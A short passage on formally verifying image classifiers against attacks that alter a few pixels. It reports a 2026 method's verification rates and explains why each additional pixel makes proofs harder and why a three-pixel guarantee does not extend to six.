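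*FocusBranch* (2026) shows the same effect on image classifiers when an attacker may change a few pixels to any value. The method decided 2,799 of 3,189 candidate instances, mostly with a 30-minute limit, compared with five hours in earlier work. It verified 99.8% of the instances with three changed pixels and 98.8% with four, but only 87.8% across all settings, which included up to six. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 80 million different sets of three pixels and about 320 trillion sets of six, so each extra pixel makes verification much harder.

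A proof for three pixels does not cover six. The user has to decide whether the narrower guarantee is still useful, and should record the input set and threshold used in the proof.
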